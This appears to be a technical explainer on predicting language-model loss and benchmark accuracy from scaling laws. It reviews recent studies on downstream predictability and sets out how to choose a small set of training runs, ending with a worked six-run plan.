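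OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, directly from compute, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much. It left out the 15 hardest problems, split the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only if every model in the fit solves every problem in a group at least occasionally, so it can't predict abilities that small models lack altogether.

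### How many tasks are predictable?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the relation between loss and score on 46 tasks, using an existing collection of models. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

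Small changes in the setup altered the results. Changing the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training corpora looked better for CoQA, a question-answering task. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second collection, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the collections. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for example, rose and fell in one collection but improved cleanly in the other.

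The 39 percent is a good reason not to assume that a given task will follow a curve, but the share of tasks that could be predicted may be higher. A task that jumps suddenly may still follow an S-curve, and a trend can be missing because the models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues give that second explanation for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which showed no trend over a narrow range of losses but a clearer one over a wider range.

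Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, replied from Apple with 130 training runs of up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the recipe fixed and skipped the loss entirely. If Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

The paper fitted runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, at 20 tokens per parameter, and used the fit to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as many operations. The average relative error was 2.0 percent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-step method. The paper attributes the difference to compounding errors.

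The 2.0 percent figure probably understates the method's error. Another table in the same paper lists errors for all twelve benchmarks, and the direct law's average there is 4.7 percent. The average for the six multiple-choice benchmarks is 1.9 percent, so the comparison may cover mainly the easier benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast was off by 5.6 points.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, excluded runs that scored within five points of random guessing, and extrapolated less than one order of magnitude. They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Lourie and colleagues counted every task in the collection, including those whose models may not have reached that amount of compute.

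A smoother measure can lower the threshold. For multiple-choice questions, Marin's Delphi project first forecasts the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, which can improve steadily while accuracy is still at chance. It then converts these to accuracy with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. Some of those models score well above chance, which helps with the problem in the table above, provided that the relationship between probability and accuracy is the same for Delphi's models.

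*Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead author as the 2025 critique, suggests skipping the forecast when the only aim is to choose between model designs. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal capabilities when their losses are equal, so the design with the better loss curve should also score better. This approach doesn't help with choosing training data.

### Forecasts with their own error bars

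*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the accuracy histories of 144 published training runs across 66 tasks. The network takes the first fifth of a new run and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts accuracy over the rest of the run. This is easier than predicting a larger model's accuracy before its training begins.

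The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task. The researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss, which was a large advantage, but the S-curves could not adjust to each run's early scores, which seem to matter most. A version of the network without token probabilities achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. On BoolQ, even the full network had an error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average score.

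The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the outcomes, and those of the version without token probabilities contained 74.6 percent. The intervals are slightly too narrow, but far better than many of those discussed earlier. The evidence is weaker than the number of outcomes suggests, because the main tests used only 18 training runs, and a run that goes unexpectedly well will tend to beat its forecasts on many tasks at once. Coverage could also be poor for unfamiliar architectures even if it is good overall.

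### When larger models did worse, then better

A forecast can get even the direction wrong when a trend reverses. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest which McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance on some of these tasks improves again at greater scale, and OpenAI found the same for GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Anyone who extended the earlier curves would have predicted a further decline.

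Those models are now old, and GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in more than size, so scale alone may not explain the recovery. The difficulty for curve fitting remains, as Lourie and colleagues still found tasks with falling or reversing scores in 2025. A power law or an S-curve can only rise or only fall, and a more flexible formula can't locate a turning point beyond the largest run.

### What the successful forecasts had in common

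The accurate forecasts of loss came from model families that each followed a single recipe. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4. The Delphi recipe sets the model's shape and learning rate from the compute budget, so the large run follows the same rule as the small ones. In the particle-physics study, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of size and budget. Because so few failures have been published for comparison, it's hard to tell from these cases alone which of the shared features mattered.

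*Small-Scale Experiments* gives better evidence because it changed one choice at a time. It fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error at that size. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error by 98 percent, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

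Longer extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Curves fitted to independent samples of 128 runs each agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because their estimated floors varied widely. A comparison between two ways of placing the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range, also depended on the floor. The design that was worse at every tested size was predicted to win eventually if each design had its own floor, but never to catch up if they shared one.

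## Which runs are worth training if only a few can be afforded?

The best choice of runs depends on what they are for. Six runs can be enough to forecast the loss at one larger scale or to estimate roughly how to split compute between model size and data, but the best six for the forecast may provide no information about the split. Researchers can compare sets of runs before training any of them, because the Jacobian, the table of derivatives introduced earlier, depends only on the planned scales and the parameters of the law. Rough guesses at those parameters are usually good enough for planning.

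### Aiming at the parameters or at the forecast

A D-optimal set of runs maximises the determinant of J^T J. With normally distributed noise, the volume of the joint confidence region for all the parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of that determinant, so a D-optimal set makes the region as small as possible. A V-optimal set instead minimises the curve's average variance over the target scales. The variance at each scale is σ² g^T (J^T J)^(-1) g, as given in the section on error bars.

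Suppose the law from the four-run example holds, and a researcher can train six models with sizes between x = 1 and x = 16 to forecast the loss at x = 64. Every model uses the same number of tokens per parameter, so a run's compute grows as x². The table lists compute as a multiple of the smallest run's.

| Six runs | Compute | Standard error of the exponent | Standard error of the curve at x = 64 |
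|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal: two each at 1, 3.2 and 16 | 535 | 4.2σ | 1.9σ |
| V-optimal: one at 1, two at 3.2, three at 16 | 790 | 4.3σ | 1.7σ |
| Cheaper: two at 1, three at 3.2, one at 16 | 289 | 4.1σ | 2.3σ |
| Spread out: two at 1, one each at 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 342 | 4.8σ | 2.4σ |

Both optimal sets use the smallest size in the range, the largest, and the same size in between. The middle size hardly depends on the guessed exponent, falling only from 3.5 to 2.9 as the guess rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The sets differ in how many runs they have at each size. The V-optimal set has half its runs at the largest size, which is closest to the target.

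Those large runs use a lot of compute. The third set trains one large model and repeats the small ones, which gives a standard error of 2.3σ with 37 percent of the V-optimal set's compute.

Optimal design assumes the formula is correct, so the first three sets cover only three sizes, too few to show that a three-parameter formula is wrong. The spread-out set can show this, but it uses slightly more compute than the third set and is slightly less precise.

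*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* estimated that a full grid over model size, dataset size, learning rate, batch size and one architectural ratio would take more than 6,000 runs and 12 petaflop-days. A generalized subset design, which keeps a balanced selection of the combinations, reduced this to 138 runs and 1.2 petaflop-days. The number of runs fell by 98 percent but the compute by only 90 percent, because the remaining runs used more compute than average.

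### Why a single ratio cannot separate size from data

If every model has the same number of tokens per parameter k, then D = kN and the two-variable law becomes

L = A N^(-α) + B k^(-β) N^(-β) + E

If the exponents are also equal, the first two terms merge:

L = (A + B k^(-α)) N^(-α) + E

Suppose loss follows E + A/N^α + B/D^α, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k, the runs determine only the combined coefficient A + B k^(-α), not A and B separately. With α = 0.35 and k = 20, for example, A = 480 and B = 2,000 give almost exactly the same losses as A = 830 and B = 1,000 at every model size. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the two laws differ by 0.14 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters.

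Real exponents are usually close but not equal. Kricheli and colleagues measured the resulting difficulty with the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of J^T J divided by the smallest, using only the columns for A and B. When D = kN, the B column is a constant times the A column times N^ε, where ε is the gap between the exponents. For a small gap, N^ε is roughly 1 + ε ln N, so the part of the B column that differs in shape from the A column is proportional to ε. The smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the square of that part, so the condition number grows as 1/ε². Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents are 0.06 apart and those in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit are 0.018 apart, so the condition number is about 11 times larger for the refit.

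Training at several ratios removes the problem if they are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues give a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value for β. The ratios pass if

variance of k^(-β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(-2β))² / target

where the variance and the mean are over the ratios, and the target is the largest acceptable condition number. They use 100, at which the uncertainty along the weakest direction is ten times that along the strongest. With β = 0.28, the ratios 20 and 400 give a variance of 0.0151 against a threshold of 0.0123 and pass. The ratios 20 and 100 give 0.0061 against 0.0128 and fail.

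The test is only a screen, because it assumes a gap of almost zero. In 432 designs with two ratios, the exact condition number was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the approximate one. For the model sizes in Kricheli and colleagues' experiments, the design with ratios 20 and 100 has an exact condition number of 80, so it meets the target after all. They recommend calculating the exact value before training, which requires only the planned model sizes and token counts, plus rough exponents.

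For a researcher who does want the split, Kricheli and colleagues recommend two ratios as far apart as possible, with half the runs at each and the same evenly spaced log sizes at both. A third ratio in between gives a check on the formula but weakens the separation. The runs at the high ratio can take most of the compute. With ten runs each at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, the ten at 400 use 95 percent of the total. Ratios of 5 and 100 are just as far apart and need a quarter of the compute. Kricheli and colleagues point out that multiplying both ratios by the same factor changes the condition number but not how precisely the runs determine A. The lower pair is therefore a reasonable way to save compute, provided that the formula still holds for models with so little training.

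### How much does the spread matter in practice?

Kricheli and colleagues screened 206 papers and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D to runs with recoverable ratios. Of these, 11 passed the test and 13 failed. Three of the failures, including DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues' comparison of 25 datasets), used a single ratio. The optimizer study by Volkova and colleagues used ratios from 30 to 200 but also failed, with a condition number of about 380.

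The split of 11 and 13 depends on several conventions. Using an exponent of 0.28 for every paper changes it to 14 and 10. Most of the failures miss the target by less than a factor of four. A pass also doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, but Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to them was faulty for other reasons.

Kricheli and colleagues compared two sets of training runs with similar numbers of runs, using models of 5 to 77 million parameters and five text collections. One set used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of 10 model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more. They fitted four laws to each set and predicted held-out runs. Predictions from the grid had the smaller error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156, against 0.237 for the other set.

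Those 1,500 comparisons are far from independent, because they come from 50 combinations of text, law and training epoch, each fitted with 30 seeds for the optimizer that searches for the parameters. No model was retrained with a new seed, so the percentage doesn't measure variance between training seeds. The grid still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. The grid was compared with 12 nearby ratios, so the result doesn't directly measure the harm from using only one.

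The advantage was much less clear elsewhere. In a preliminary test with ratios from 10 to 15, the grid won 19 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. Kricheli and colleagues also reanalysed 984 fully trained runs from five earlier studies, drawing narrow and wide subsets of equal size. The wide subsets won only 47 percent of the time. They did better in these five studies when the difference in spread was larger, but adding five collections of training trajectories almost eliminated this effect. For models of 1 billion parameters and above, the data were inconclusive about whether the effect exists.

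A wide grid reduces the uncertainty from noise, but it also lets any error in the formula distort the fit more. That may explain why wide subsets often did worse. The algebra holds at any scale, so a single ratio never identifies the split well when the exponents are close. The size of the benefit for prediction is established only for very small models with one architecture, English text and one training recipe.

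### How many models, and how many seeds?

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) studied the choice of runs empirically in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to subsets of the smaller models in a family, and used them to predict the loss of the largest. Most of the models, including GPT-3, OPT and Pythia, are now old.

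They call five models "a safe bet" and find that more models make the predictions more robust, even if the extra ones are small. Larger models usually helped too. One unlucky model, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, could spoil a fit, and cross-validation did not detect the problem.

The advice is a rule of thumb, since the families covered such different ranges that Choshen and colleagues could not combine them into one recommendation. It also assumes a loose standard of accuracy, because they regard an error of 4 percent as about the best one can typically expect, while several forecasts in the previous section were off by less than 1 percent. Five final losses alone would leave no degrees of freedom for their five-parameter law, but their fits had more data points because they also used checkpoints.

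Choshen and colleagues recommend spending extra runs on new sizes instead of repeated seeds, because a new size also brings a new seed. The D-optimal set instead repeats three sizes, and if the formula is right, repeats at well-chosen sizes are at least as informative as new sizes. New sizes are safer because they can also show that the formula is wrong. One cheap repeat is still worthwhile because it helps distinguish a wrong formula from an unlucky seed.

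### Borrowing parameters from another family

Choshen and colleagues also tried to use fewer models by taking A and α from an earlier study and fitting only the other parameters. For OLMo, predictions from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were within 1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. For OPT-175B, the errors were 37, 25 and 15 percent when they extrapolated from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent across all families, so borrowing A and α can give worse predictions than using no scaling law.

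Three combinations of the five scaling-law parameters account for 99.5 percent of the variation in fitted values between families, with A rising with α and B with β. This could mean that scaling laws have fewer than five free parameters. But the same pattern would appear if every family had the same law and each fit landed on a different one of the many parameter combinations that match its data almost equally well. The correlation therefore isn't good evidence that borrowing from another family is safe.

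### Can checkpoints stand in for runs?

A single run can produce dozens of checkpoints at almost no extra cost, but training a separate run for every length is expensive. According to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), fitting a law to final losses under one learning-rate schedule takes more than 10 full runs.

Choshen and colleagues found that predictions were substantially more accurate when they used checkpoints from throughout training rather than only the end of each run. They recommend dropping the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss is erratic. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this reduced errors from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. The rule does not work for very small runs, because a 50-million-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter sees only 1 billion tokens.

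The survey by Li and colleagues compared fits to final losses alone, to all checkpoints, and to checkpoints excluding those from the first 10, 20 or 50 percent of training. The benefit was less consistent there and depended on other choices in the analysis.

An obvious objection is that checkpoints from one run share its seed, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose there are m checkpoints per run and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. For estimating the average loss, they are worth

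m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is only 1.1. An analysis that treats 100 such checkpoints from five runs as independent would give a standard error that is 4.3 times too small.

Checkpoints can still improve a prediction. They show how the loss falls as one model sees more data, and an error that raises the whole curve by the same amount does not change its slope. Choshen and colleagues measured the gains they report on models left out of the fit, so those gains are real. Resampling whole runs, with all their checkpoints, avoids the mistake of counting checkpoints as separate runs when calculating an interval.

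The shared learning-rate schedule is harder to deal with because it causes a bias. Halfway through a typical run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. Every run has this bias, so averaging more runs won't remove it. Choshen and colleagues assumed the effect was negligible, but suggest it might explain why early checkpoints fit badly.

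*Universal scaling law* reports that, at any fixed fraction of training, the losses of different models follow a power law with the same exponent as the final losses but a different coefficient and floor. Fitting one curve to a mixture of halfway and final losses is therefore biased, because the points come from two different curves. If this result holds generally, halfway losses alone would give the right exponent but the wrong floor. To get final losses at several training lengths, a researcher can keep the learning rate constant and branch off a short decay at each length. Each branch then ends like a finished run, although the branches still share a seed.

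### Letting each result choose the next run

The designs so far fix every run in advance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, choose runs one at a time from a list of candidates:

1. Fit the law to the runs so far from 64 starting points, and group the solutions that make similar predictions at the target scales.
2. For each candidate, estimate how much its result would reduce the squared prediction error at the target. The estimate includes the uncertainty within each group of solutions and the disagreement between groups.
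3. Divide that reduction by the candidate's cost to the power 0.4, and train the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result and repeat until the budget runs out.

When the expected reduction in error is divided by cost to the power 0.4, a run that costs ten times as much must be expected to reduce error 2.5 times as much to score equally. Dividing by the full cost favoured cheap runs too strongly, while ignoring cost wasted small budgets on expensive runs.

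The second step is the main difference from ordinary V-optimal design, which uses only the best current fit. If two near-optimal fits give different predictions for the target, the method searches for a run whose result would distinguish between them.

The researchers tested the method on eight tasks with 65 laws, using runs that others had already trained. The budget was 10 percent of the cost of all available runs for six tasks and 50 percent for the other two. This table gives the R-squared at the target scales, averaged over the eight tasks:

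| How the runs were chosen | Average R-squared |
|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 0.29 |
| At random | 0.34 |
| D-optimal | 0.61 |
| V-optimal | 0.77 |
| *Spend Less, Fit Better* | 0.79 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing runs to improve predictions at the target, which V-optimal design also does. Considering several fits at once adds little on average. A well-chosen subset of runs can give better predictions than the full set because the formulas are imperfect, and a fit to many small runs may match them well at the expense of the large ones.

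The average also does not show that the method failed on one task, predicting loss from learning rate, batch size, model size and data. It scored 0.22 there and the full set scored only 0.04, so being close to full-data accuracy meant little. For most of the tasks, the researchers also had formulas that already ranked highly on a public leaderboard, and they left out one task because its formulas fitted badly. Someone studying a new method would not know in advance which formula to use.

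The method saves compute but can still require many runs. It starts by training the 2.5 runs per parameter that need the least compute, which is 13 runs for the two-variable law. For a nine-parameter law fitted to the Farseer runs, this warm start takes 23 runs but only 0.03 percent of the compute for the full set. Someone who can train only six runs would never finish the warm start, but it may not be necessary. Starting with a single run instead gave an average score of 0.788 at the full budget, compared with 0.786 with the warm start.

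### A plan for six runs

Suppose the aim is to forecast the loss of a model with 3.2 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The spread-out set from the first table gives this plan, if size 1 is a 50-million-parameter model:

| Run | Parameters | Relative compute | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 1 | fit |
| 2 | 50 million, new seed | 1 | repeat |
| 3 | 100 million | 4 | fit |
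| 4 | 200 million | 16 | fit |
| 5 | 400 million | 64 | fit |
| 6 | 800 million | 256 | held-out test, then fit |

The six runs together take 8 percent of the target's compute, or about 115 GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed in the first section. Before starting, the researcher writes down the formula (a power law with a floor) and how large an error on run 6 would count as a failure.

The two smallest runs, which differ only in their random seed, come first. If the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.003, their losses should differ by around 0.004. A difference of 0.02 would suggest that training is unstable, and the researcher can fix that before paying for larger runs.

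The researcher then uses the first five runs to forecast run 6. In the example, the standard error for one new run is 2.4σ, or 0.007. A pure power law would miss by about 0.06, so this test would reveal a missing floor. If the forecast passes, the researcher refits the curve to all six runs and predicts the target, where the standard error for a new run is 2.6σ, or 0.008. With three degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.025, compared with an expected improvement of 0.146 between run 6 and the target. If earlier repeats have already established σ, the interval shrinks to ±0.015.

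The plan gives no information about the split between model size and data, because every run uses the same ratio. A researcher who needs the split could train three model sizes at each of two ratios instead. Fitting the five-parameter law to those six runs leaves one degree of freedom, with no repeat and no held-out run.

It also leaves the exponent at about 0.35 ± 0.05, too imprecise to rank two methods by how fast they improve. One repeat can reveal gross instability but can't measure the noise, because the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to 32 times it. The held-out test is also easier than the real forecast, since run 6 is only twice the size of the largest fitted model, while the target is four times the size of run 6. Once run 6 is part of the fit, no independent check remains.

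Finally, the plan doesn't include tuning, which can take as much compute as the runs themselves. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small models are the most sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Even that threshold is loose, since it is roughly 0.3 nats per token, or about 100 times the standard deviation between seeds. Trying 64 configurations of the smallest model would add 19 percent to the plan's compute. Trying 64 at 100 million parameters would take as much compute as run 6.
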